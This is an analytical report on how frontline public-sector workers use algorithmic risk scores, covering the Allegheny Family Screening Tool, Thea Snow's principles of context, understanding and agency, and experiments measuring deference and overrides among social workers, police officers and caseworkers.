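# Human–Machine Interaction in Public-Sector Algorithmic Decisions: Local Context, Practitioner Understanding and Practitioner Agency

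## Risk scores at the front line and three principles for their use

Decision support tools are software that scores people or recommends what to do about them. Public agencies in several countries give these tools to frontline practitioners but leave the decisions to them. Frontline practitioners are public employees who make decisions about individual people, such as social workers who take reports about children, job counsellors and police officers. A typical output is a risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of a defined future event.

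The quality of the resulting decisions depends on both the accuracy of the score and how practitioners use it. Practitioners get no benefit from an accurate score if they ignore it, and they repeat its errors if they follow it every time. In 2019 Thea Snow, who then worked at the British innovation foundation Nesta, proposed three principles for introducing such tools: attend to the local context, build practitioners' understanding, and preserve their agency.

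### One referral, from the call to the decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 1.2 million residents and includes the city of Pittsburgh. In August 2016 its Department of Human Services (DHS) began to use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it the first automated predictive risk model to aid decisions in child protection. (The second and third of them helped to build it.)

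The process starts with a referral, a report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. State staff sort each referral before the county sees it. If the allegation meets the statutory definition of abuse, the law requires an investigation regardless of the score. Most of the rest allege neglect, and the county may either screen these referrals in (send them for investigation) or screen them out (close them without one). According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017 fell into this discretionary group.

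A county call screener handles each referral, usually in 30 to 60 minutes. The screener records what the caller says about the incident, the children and the alleged perpetrator, checks the details against official records, and adds anyone else in the household. The screener can also look these people up in a county data warehouse, which links records from 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings. Each referral has hundreds of data elements. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that it is hard for a person to use so many systematically. Before 2016, the county expected screeners to review the records but gave them little guidance on how to weigh them and could not confirm that anyone had looked. Screeners also did not find out what had happened to the families. When researchers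 used the model to score old referrals, they found that staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model placed at highest risk and had screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases.

Now the screener clicks once and the software calculates a score. It uses records about every child and adult on the referral: earlier referrals, contact with the courts, the jail and other county services, and information from the child's birth record. Race is not an input, though several inputs correlate with it. In the first version, a logistic regression combined more than 100 such factors. It multiplied each factor by a weight, added the results, and converted the sum into a probability, which the screener saw as a number from 1 to 20.

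The model predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates, which is not quite the same as predicting abuse. The county's public page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but a child can come to harm without being removed. The county defends its choice of outcome on the ground that a judge orders removals in a process that includes lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome does not merely repeat the agency's own decisions. That seems only partly right, because cases usually reach the judge through an investigation by the agency.

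The prediction is also far from certain. At launch, the county put the first version's accuracy at 70 percent, measured by the area under the curve. This means that if one child who later entered foster care and one who did not were picked at random, the model would give the first child the higher score about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

The screener's display depends on the children's scores and ages. Suppose a referral covers two children, with scores of 12 and 16. The screener sees only the higher score, 16, and the software suggests no decision. If the higher score were 19 and one of the children were under 16, the screener would see no number, only a notice that a "high-risk protocol" applies, with the referral already set to screen in. If neither score were above 12 and both children were at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" would set the referral to screen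 out. Allegheny County DHS (2024) described these rules in April 2024, and the cutoffs have changed over the years.

The screener then makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Supervisors may depart from either default, but in the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, closing a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while investigating a low-risk one requires no special approval. Supervisors still depart from both defaults. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff screened in 61 percent of the referrals flagged for automatic screen-in over the two years from December 2016. Under the same version of the tool, they also screened in 31 percent of the referrals with low scores.

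The score is not used after this point. The investigator, who works from a different office and never sees the score, visits the home and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. If the county opens a case, the family may be monitored or receive services. Only a court can order a child's removal.

Other agencies have built the same kind of prediction into a different routine. In the Colorado process that *Better Together?* (2025) describes, a hotline worker only records the allegation, and a team of about five people discusses it and recommends a course of action. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, such teams review the family's history and the new report and reach a first assessment together before they open the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that the model there used 460 predictors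 drawn from past records and nothing from the new report, so the team had information that the score left out. The screen also showed what each score meant in practice. A child with a score of 20, the highest possible, had a 35 percent chance of placement outside the home within two years, so about two in three such children would not be placed. That risk may still be ample reason to investigate, but a worker could not tell from "20 out of 20" alone that placement was the less likely outcome.

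All of these arrangements are decision support as opposed to full automation, in which the software's output takes effect without a person choosing it. The line between the two is not sharp. A score of 16 with no recommendation attached leaves the whole decision to the supervisor, but a default that only a supervisor can undo already supplies an answer for the person to accept or object to.

### Discretion and satisficing

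The supervisor's freedom to close a referral with a score of 19 is an example of discretion, which is a practitioner's freedom to choose, within the rules, between outcomes for a person. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made discretion central to the study of public administration in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, and researchers still often call frontline practitioners "street-level bureaucrats". Lipsky argued that they use intuition, simplification and routine to cope with complex decisions.

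Lipsky's work builds on that of Herbert Simon, who argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that administrators are only "boundedly rational" because they cannot list every option or collect every relevant fact. They therefore satisfice, which means they look at what they can in the time they have and settle on a decision that is good enough, though not necessarily the best. Nesta's *Human vs Machine*, a blog post by Snow, applies this idea to Molly, an imagined London social worker who answers calls about children's welfare. Social workers in such teams told Snow that managers expected them to handle 10 to 15 cases a day. At that pace, Molly can read the notes and perhaps telephone the family or a teacher, but then she has to rely on intuition.

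Psychologists have long disagreed about whether that is a bad thing. One school, naturalistic decision-making, grew out of research on chess masters and fire commanders, who act well without calculating every contingency because long experience has taught them to recognise patterns. The other, the heuristics-and-biases school of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, stresses how often intuition leads to systematic error. Both schools accept that expert intuition and bias exist, and they differ mainly over which one dominates. This matters for decision support because a social worker who departs from the score adds something if such hunches are usually expert, but deprives the agency of the score's benefit if they are usually biased.

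### Four words for what practitioners do

Deference, or automation bias, means following a tool's output without adequate independent judgment. It covers both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the tool raised no alarm. In Snow's example, a caller tells Molly that a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. The tool rates the child low risk, and Molly closes the case despite her misgivings.

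People show algorithm aversion when they disregard a tool's output, often after seeing it make a mistake. Molly never opens the tool's briefing because she thinks it oversimplifies her cases and devalues her fifteen years of experience.

An override is narrower than either of these. It is a single decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whatever the reason, and a practitioner can override a tool because she took it seriously. For example, Molly sees a low rating for a child who has missed a week of school, telephones the mother, who sounds acutely unwell, and escalates the case. Snow calls this kind of use artificing, from "artificial" and "satisficing". The practitioner combines the tool's output with her own judgment and decides on the basis of both. Snow distinguishes expert artificing, where the practitioner contributes real expertise, from biased artificing, where she contributes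 something like a vivid memory of another case.

Someone who sees only the scores and the decisions cannot tell these behaviours apart. A worker who screens out a high-scoring referral may be averse to the tool or may have judged the case carefully, and one who screens it in may be deferring to the tool or may have reached the same decision anyway. Experimenters partly address this by recording the practitioner's answer before showing the tool's, then measuring the switch rate, which is how often practitioners who initially disagree change to the tool's answer. Snow's later article on the subject incorrectly cites the Allegheny evaluation as showing that 39 percent of practitioners did not refer cases when the tool mandated it, and treats this as possible aversion. The evaluation's figure is a share of referrals, not of practitioners, as staff followed the flag in 61 percent of the flagged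 cases. This is compatible with every supervisor overriding some flags and nobody ignoring the tool. The flag also only set a default and did not mandate a decision.

### The three principles

Snow set out the principles in Nesta's *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a guide for public bodies that are about to introduce predictive tools. She wrote about the people who would have to use the software, while most guidance at the time dealt with its design, biases and legal footing. She argues that artificing is the best way to use such a tool, because tools can process far more data than a person can but are poor at predicting rare events and often learn from incomplete or biased records, while practitioners bring empathy and knowledge of practice. On this view, the principles should guard against both deference and aversion.

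The first principle, context, is that an agency should take account of practitioners' working conditions when it introduces a tool. These include time pressure, existing computer systems, and whether services exist for the people the tool flags. Staff are more likely to use a tool that fits these conditions, so the principle mainly addresses aversion. It is less strongly linked to deference, through the guide's warning that human bias persists after a tool is introduced and its advice to train staff not to rely on a score just because it matches their own view.

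Understanding where the data come from and how the tool performs is meant to give practitioners enough trust in the tool to use it. Because they also know its limits, they should be less inclined to follow it blindly.

The third principle, agency, also addresses both rejection of the tool and over-reliance on it. Practitioners who keep a real say in the decision, and in how the tool is introduced into their work, have less reason to feel displaced and reject it. Knowing that the judgment is still theirs should also discourage them from handing it over to the tool. The guide breaks the three principles down into eleven checklist items.

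### The interviews behind them

Much of this rests on a small set of interviews, which Snow (2021) reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, published in *Data & Policy*. She spoke for about an hour with each of 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites. The sites had three tools between them, one American and two British. One applied fixed rules written by people, and the other two used machine learning. At two sites, practitioners were not yet using the tool in everyday work, so their answers were informed guesses about what they would do.

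Snow asked each person questions and also presented three invented but realistic cases. In one, the tool marks a child as high risk, although the practitioner's own dealings with the child have raised no concerns. In another, the tool rates a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance. The week before, however, the practitioner's team had closed an almost identical case in which the child turned out to be suffering abuse.

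She then sorted people by how they described their use of the tool. Nine were artificing, which in practice meant they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of it. One said, "I'm not going to take what the tool says as gospel", and described exploring whatever it raised with the family before reaching a conclusion. Others used it to prioritize cases or to check a decision they had already made. Five fell under aversion because they said the tool had no effect on their decisions. One showed deference. The groups add up to 15 because one person combined artificing with aversion and another combined artificing with deference.

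Seven of the nine who were artificing also showed signs of bias. Most often they treated the boy with poor attendance more cautiously because of the previous week's mistake, which Snow interprets as recall bias. Some did so because they already believed that poor attendance signals trouble at home, which she interprets as confirmation bias. Both interpretations are open to question. A practitioner who has just learned that a near-identical case involved hidden abuse has some new evidence about such cases. Snow concedes that she cannot rule out this more rational explanation, though several interviewees described themselves as worried or "overly sensitive". The practitioner who stressed attendance was a specialist in domestic abuse who named it as an associated factor, which someone from the naturalistic school might call expertise. The count of seven therefore depends a good deal on what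 the interviewer counts as bias.

The aversion group raises a similar problem. In Snow's evidence, one practitioner said she would still telephone the school if a colleague was worried about a child's attendance, even if the tool showed attendance of 100 percent. This could be disregard for the tool or, equally, a sensible check on a record that might be out of date.

The only case of deference came from a user of the rule-based tool. Early in the interview she said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when asked to imagine a child with five flags whom she had met and not worried about, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects that this was caution more than trust in the tool, and notes that nobody in the study offered to close a case against their own judgment because the score was low, which would be clearer evidence of deference. Training may also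 partly explain why deference was rare. One interviewee reported that staff were told not to base decisions solely on the tool, so at least some of them knew which answer their employer approved of.

From the same interviews Snow drew five conditions that separated those who combined tool and judgment from those who ignored the tool:

- Understanding of the tool. People who were artificing could name many of its data sources and, for the machine-learning tools, the event it predicted. Among those who ignored it, one answered "I have no clue" when asked how the score came about, and a common mistake was to think that the tools used only numbers, when both machine-learning tools also drew on case notes.
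- Their view of human judgment. The first group spoke of their own limits, such as growing numb to families who come back again and again. The second thought face-to-face observation superior, and tended to hold the tool to a standard of near perfection.
- Whether they saw value in the tool. Some felt it made them faster or less likely to miss something; others doubted that anyone would miss it if it went.
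- A chance to modify it or give feedback. Two users of the rule-based tool both knew that its data were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result and ignored the tool. The other had joined a pilot to make the data more current, and used it.
- Agreement with their expectations. People were comfortable with a tool that mostly confirmed what they already thought, and doubted one that surprised them.

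The last of these is a poor reason to use a tool, as Snow herself says, because a score can improve a decision only when it differs from the practitioner's first view.

The interviews cannot show whether the five conditions are causes, although the principles of understanding and agency more or less rest on the assumption that they are. People who dislike a tool may never bother to learn how it works, in which case aversion produces the ignorance and explaining the tool will not reduce the aversion. Practitioners who had used the same tool and received the same training also differed enormously in how well they understood it, and neither the training nor the design of the screen appeared to explain the difference. The guide nonetheless relies heavily on training and screen design.

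### What the study and the guide leave open

Snow presents the study as generating a theory rather than testing one. With only thirteen people, it can't show how common any pattern is, and little can be concluded from the absence of a visible link between use of the tool and age or experience. The tools' developers arranged the interviews, and many local authorities were unwilling to take part because of press attention, so the sites that did may have been unusually comfortable with their tools.

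The larger difficulty is that the study records what people said about their use of a tool. The practitioner with the five flags contradicted her own account within the hour. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed discussions from recordings of real meetings in Douglas County and found only two in which a high score changed the decision. The settings differ, so this does not refute Snow's count of nine. But most of the practitioners she classed as artificing had only to be willing to change a decision, which is a much lower standard than changing one.

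The study also did not measure outcomes, so it cannot show whether children fared better when practitioners combined the score with their own judgment than when they ignored the score or simply followed it. Evidence on outcomes came from later studies. For example, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals, found fewer later maltreatment referrals when supervisors had access to a score.

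This matters for the guide because its advice assumes that combining is best. In 2019 Snow called artificing the optimal approach, but in the 2021 article she wrote that there was not yet any empirical evidence that it was superior, and proposed it as a hypothesis for others to test. Her reasons for it are plausible, but they show only that a person could correct a tool's errors, not that people under time pressure will correct more errors than they introduce.

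The guide states two further assumptions. The first is that the agency is working to ensure that its tool is ethical, transparent and of high quality. If the tool is poor, practitioners are sensible to ignore it, and a programme to overcome their aversion would make decisions worse. Before using the checklist, an agency therefore has to establish that its tool is good enough to influence decisions. The second assumption is that predictive tools will inevitably spread in the public sector. The guide does include two threshold questions from the child-protection scholar Eileen Munro, who asks whether the agency has effective methods and sufficient resources to meet the needs that a tool identifies. But it treats a negative answer mainly as a cause of staff reluctance, when it could also be a reason not to buy the tool.

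Allegheny's predictive tool did not learn continuously, so Snow's guide is wrong about it when it describes predictive tools as "constantly learning" and adjusting to new information, a claim it advises managers to repeat to their staff. The tool's developers fitted the first version to nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. The county used that version from August 2016 until November 2018, when it switched to a rebuilt model, and further updates followed in January and July 2019. A family's score can change when its records change, but the formula for calculating it stays the same until someone replaces it. A social worker who thinks the tool is constantly learning may assume that it has already learned from the mistake she noticed last month, and trust it more than she should.

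## How deference and overriding are measured, and what experiments with officials show

Most agencies can calculate how often their staff's decisions match a tool's output, because the software stores both. A competent worker and an accurate tool will often reach the same answer independently, so a high rate of agreement is not necessarily evidence of deference. Some agreement also arises by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. If a worker and a tool each answer "no" in 90 percent of cases, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree 82 percent of the time.

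*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. To learn how often the tool changed a decision, a researcher has to know or estimate what the judges would have decided without it.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest way to measure whether a worker defers to a tool or overrides it is to ask for her own answer, then let her revise it after she sees the tool's.

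Suppose a worker goes through 100 yes-or-no cases in this way. Her first answer matches the tool's in 80 of them. In the other 20, the tool is right 12 times and she is right 8 times. She switches to the tool's answer in 4 of the 20, and the tool is right in 3 of those 4.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the tool ÷ all cases | 84 ÷ 100 = 84% |
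| Override rate | Final decisions that depart from the tool ÷ all cases | 16 ÷ 100 = 16% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the tool's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Share of right switches | Switches to a correct answer ÷ all switches | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Share of wrong switches | Switches to an incorrect answer ÷ all switches | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

Among the 20 disagreements, she started with 8 correct answers, gained 3 and lost 1, so she ended with 10.

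If nobody abandons an answer that the tool shares, the final agreement rate *A* depends on the initial agreement rate *a* and the switch rate *s*:

*A* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

The first worker's final agreement rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84, or 84 percent. A second worker who first agrees in 60 of 100 cases and then switches in 24 of the remaining 40 also ends at 84 percent, but with a switch rate of 60 percent. A third who first agrees in 84 cases and never switches has the same final rate. All three would have the same agreement rate in the agency's records.

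A low switch rate is not necessarily good. If the first worker had followed the tool in all 20 disagreements, she would have been right 12 times instead of 10. By switching, she corrected 3 of her 12 mistakes (25 percent) and gave up 1 of her 8 correct answers (12.5 percent). The more the first percentage exceeds the second, the better a worker is at telling good advice from bad. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) calls the goal "appropriate reliance", which it defines as neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

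Published figures often use different denominators. *Man and machine* also cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If that is a share of all cases, the comparable figure for the worker above is 4 percent, not 20.

These measures ignore the 80 cases of initial agreement, although some of those answers may be wrong, and a worker who sees a matching score may decide not to make one more telephone call. Asking for a first answer can also affect the final one, because people may defend a position they have written down. Some people would revise their answer on a second look even without advice, so a careful experiment needs a comparison group that gets the second look without the tool.

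It is also hard to judge which decision was right. A supervisor who closes a referral may never learn what happened to the child. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) considers an algorithm that recommends jobseekers for employment programmes according to their predicted risk of unemployment. The jobseeker with the highest risk may not be the one a programme would help most, so a caseworker can have good reason to override the recommendation even when the prediction is accurate. A study that scored her decision against the prediction would count it as a mistake.

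### What each research design can identify

Agencies rarely record what officials would decide before seeing a tool's output, so studies of real decisions have to rely on other evidence. Override logs are the easiest to obtain. They show where staff depart from the tool, for example whether overrides cluster in one office or at one end of the scale, but they don't record what staff would have decided without it.

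A before-and-after comparison uses past decisions to estimate what officials would have decided without the tool. If supervisors used to investigate low-risk and high-risk families at similar rates and the rates diverge after the tool's launch, the tool may be the reason. But a new tool often comes with new training, new rules and extra attention from managers, any of which could have the same effect. The mix of cases can also change.

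Randomised access deals with this by having the software show the score in a random set of cases and withhold it in the rest, as in Baron and colleagues' trial. The difference between the two groups is the effect of showing the score. That effect is an average, so if the score leads staff to investigate ten more families and leave ten others alone, the overall investigation rate does not change. Researchers can look for such shifts by comparing families with similar scores, but they cannot tell in which individual cases the score changed someone's mind.

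None of these designs shows directly whether staff catch a tool's mistakes, which requires cases where the score was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used a technical fault in Allegheny County that had put miscalculated scores in front of call screeners. The researchers also had the correct scores, so they could check which of the two the screeners' decisions tracked. This comes closest to a test of deference in real work, but it depends on an accident, and on the errors being unrelated to anything else unusual about the affected cases. When a screener's decisions track the correct score, it is also not clear whether the screener spotted the error or read the family's records and ignored the score.

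Transcripts of case discussions, such as those from Douglas County, can show the reasons people give and occasionally the moment when a score changes the plan, but they don't show any influence that nobody mentions.

Vignettes, which are invented cases that participants decide in a survey, give the researcher the most control. The researcher can make the tool wrong on purpose, which would be unethical with real families, and can vary a single detail, such as a person's ethnic background, while holding everything else constant. The drawback is that participants' decisions have no consequences for anyone.

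### Advice that contradicts other evidence

In 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published an early test of automation bias in public administration, using vignettes. In three studies in the Netherlands, participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of how a teacher would perform and evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people overrate machines, they should follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's.

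Neither the 605 members of the public in the first study nor the 904 in the second followed advice more readily when it was attributed to an algorithm. This does not rule out automation bias, because participants who followed advice too readily whatever its source would have produced the same null result. The finding therefore offers only limited reassurance to a manager who worries that staff will follow a bad score.

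The second study also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it confirms existing beliefs, including stereotypes. It varied the ethnic background of the teacher for whom the advice predicted poor performance. Participants were more inclined to follow the prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and to a similar degree whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The algorithm therefore did not create the bias, but it did not remove it either, as advocates of such tools often promise it will. If people accept harsh advice about one group and question it about another, even an unbiased tool will lead to unequal decisions.

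The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Participants again followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but this time they showed no selective adherence. The study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

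That is plausible, but the third study changed both the participants and the timing. Civil servants may always have been less prone to this bias than the general public. They may also have recognised what the survey was testing and given the answer they knew to be proper, which would tell us little about how they act in a busy week. The second study's result may also have been partly luck. On this evidence, I would not treat selective adherence to ethnic stereotypes as an established habit among officials, or conclude that the scandal ended it.

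### Advice that contradicts professional judgment

Professional experience, like stereotypes, is a kind of prior belief, and it is the main reason for keeping a person in charge of the decision. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), tested how police officers respond when a recommendation contradicts their experience. Local contacts in the Dutch police sent an online survey to about 400 street-level officers, and 124 completed at least one scenario, for a total of 294 answers.

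The scenarios were a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help fence off the area by choosing one of two locations where the suspects might pass. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had learned from interviews with officers which location police would normally favour. For the cash-machine robbery, it was the one near the highway, because such robbers almost always escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a short reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee via the highway.

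Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

In the researchers' model, trust in the AI was 0.38 points lower when it went against professional judgment (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The estimated effect of explanations was a gain of about 0.13 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.40. The study therefore found no clear benefit from explaining, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment with retired police officers and lay people, explanations that combined text and visuals raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

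Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". I think this goes somewhat further than their data. They randomised whether the advice fitted professional judgment and tested the effect on trust. They then examined whether trust was correlated with following the advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28 percent higher odds of choosing the recommended location, and the interval only just excluded zero. Officers also did not reject the contrary advice outright, since its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

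The study also cannot provide a switch rate, because the officers gave no first answer and "professional judgment" meant what police in general would think, rather than what the individual officer thought. The survey included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown where officers would go unaided, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their registered hypotheses.

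Selten and colleagues describe this pattern as confirmation bias, but lower trust in surprising advice is an error only if officers discount it by more than their own knowledge justifies. An experienced officer who knows that robbers take the highway has a reason to doubt a system that points the other way. The scenarios had no correct location, so the experiment cannot show whether officers discounted the advice too much. Whether this selective adherence protects the public from bad tools or preserves officers' bad habits depends on whether the officers or the system are right more often when they disagree.

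### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

An experiment can show more when the correct answers are known. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. They are not public employees and do not decide claims, but they work with the same rules as the officials who do. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility, such as whether a pensioner may deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. The researchers made the questions hard by basing them on errors that auditors find in real cases.

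A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 participants also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the survey in advance, so they could set the share that were correct anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

The control group got 49 percent right. Caseworkers with a poor chatbot (53 to 73 percent accurate) scored 8 percentage points higher, and those with a very good one (96 to 100 percent) scored 27 points higher. On average, then, the suggestions helped. The averages conceal what happened when a suggestion was wrong. On the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the results were:

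| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures allow a rough version of the calculation by opportunity from the worked example. Without help, caseworkers got 62 percent of answers wrong, and correct suggestions cut that by 35 percentage points, a little over half. They got the other 38 percent right, and wrong suggestions reduced that share by about half. These are net effects from comparing groups, since nobody recorded a first answer, but they suggest that wrong suggestions influenced these caseworkers almost as strongly as correct ones did. On easy questions, where lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for errors, a wrong suggestion lowered the score from 75 to 30 percent.

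The same caseworkers also turned down a lot of good advice. With almost perfect chatbots they scored only 76 percent, though accepting every suggestion would have given them at least 96. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70 percent of the time whatever its quality, and their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Those who followed more suggestions still tended to score higher, even though they also accepted more wrong ones, because caseworkers on their own did only about as well as the worst chatbot.

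This does not necessarily contradict the Dutch finding of no automation bias, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert, while Gosciak and colleagues compared having a suggestion with having none. People may well follow an algorithm just as they would a knowledgeable colleague, and still make mistakes by following it. The caseworkers also had less knowledge to weigh against the advice than the police officers did, as only 4 percent described themselves as very familiar with the material. Deference may depend a good deal on whether practitioners already have a firm view, but the results on the easy questions show that this cannot be the whole explanation.

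### Does a vignette predict conduct at work?

To make their scenarios realistic, Selten and colleagues tested them with officers beforehand, and participants rated how well they could relate to the scenarios at 5.24 out of 7 on average. Like Gosciak and colleagues, they kept inattentive participants in the main analysis, reasonably arguing that practitioners are not always attentive at work either. In the Los Angeles study, 37 percent failed an attention check. But Gosciak and colleagues also asked participants not to look anything up, which made the task less realistic because a real caseworker who doubts a chatbot can open the policy manual.

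Surveys also leave out the workload and consequences of real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier research suggesting that these have opposite effects on deference. Time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on a tool, so officials could look more independent in a calm survey than they are at work. An anonymous survey could also make them look more deferential than they are, because having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Correcting a vignette result for both requires knowing which effect is stronger in the office concerned.

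An officer who answers three scenarios has no chance to learn how good the system is. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mostly occurs in fields that have used highly reliable systems for years. Police forces and welfare offices mostly had not, so their officers may have been cautious because such systems were new to them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends which effects to estimate, and how to design the experiments, when people use an algorithm repeatedly.

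*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a field experiment in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where an algorithm predicted how long each new jobseeker would stay unemployed. The sample covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting with a jobseeker, the caseworker recorded her own forecast. The software then showed her the algorithm's prediction for a random half of her cases. Because the clients and supervisors were real, the experiment shows behaviour that a survey can miss.

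About three months later, caseworkers gave a second forecast, which is available for 1,174 jobseekers. They had revised their views in both groups, presumably because they had got to know the jobseekers. Seeing the algorithm's prediction added only a modest change, mainly where it predicted a short spell of unemployment. On its own, this result suggests that the tool had hardly any influence.

Yet the predictions changed what caseworkers did. The service wanted them to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, they became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with jobseekers predicted to find work quickly, and those jobseekers left unemployment sooner. Sanctions, programme places and the number of job applications required barely changed.

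Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers put extra effort into jobseekers with optimistic predictions to avoid blame. Supervisors in Swiss job centres monitor how long people stay unemployed. If a jobseeker with no prediction on file is still out of work after six months, the caseworker can say the case was difficult, but if the algorithm had forecast two months, the delay looks like her fault. In the control group, caseworkers did not favour people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler theory that they prefer easy cases. The experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so the role of blame remains an inference.

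An ordinary vignette would not have shown this effect, because it includes no supervisor and usually ends once the participant answers. The measures of reliance would not have shown it either, because they track movement towards the tool's answer, and here the forecasts hardly moved, although the caseworkers' time changed.

The Fribourg algorithm, however, predicted poorly. It explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3 percent. Caseworkers who gave it little weight were probably right to do so, and the result is therefore little evidence of how they would treat a more accurate prediction.

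## What child-protection workers do with risk scores

The evidence from child protection covers a longer period than the Fribourg experiment, and the predictions are better. Staff in Allegheny County have used a risk score since 2016, and a software fault in the tool's early years let researchers examine the decisions staff made when the score was wrong.

### The mandatory screen-in and its overrides

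The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated two scores for each child, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The placement score ranked the risk of removal from home. The other score ranked the chance of a new referral within two years if the county did not investigate. The screener saw the highest score of either kind on the referral.

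The software also marked a referral as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's placement score was 18 or more, whatever the re-referral score. A child with a placement score of 14 and a re-referral score of 19 therefore did not trigger the flag. A screener who closed that referral would not have gone against a recommendation, even though the re-referral score was high.

Despite its name, the flag only set a default. A screener could still recommend closing a flagged referral if a supervisor approved. Allegheny County DHS reported that staff departed from the default in 39 percent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018, which is the figure Snow misread.

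Other counts are lower. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which covers August 2016 to December 2017, staff did not screen in 34 percent of flagged cases. An earlier study that Allegheny County DHS cited in 2024 put supervisors' overrides at about a quarter. The periods overlap, and the researchers did not all select referrals in the same way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, for example, leaves out families already under investigation, because the screener makes no decision about them. The differences between the counts therefore don't show that staff overrode the tool more often as they got used to it.

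Comparing decisions before and after the launch gives a rough estimate of the flag's effect, which the figures above do not show. Before the launch, staff screened in 58 percent of the cases that the rule would have flagged. Afterwards, they screened in 71 percent of the cases that a correct calculation would have flagged. If nothing else changed, the tool reversed a net 13 of every 42 decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, or 31 percent, which is the closest the Allegheny data come to a switch rate.

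However, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) lists several other reforms that came with the tool's full implementation in December 2016. The county stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for every household with a child aged four to six, and call screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began to recommend decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* mentions no such reforms and attributes the increase to the tool. The timing partly supports this. The screen-in rate for the highest-risk cases jumped in August 2016, four months before full implementation, but the later part of the increase is harder to attribute.

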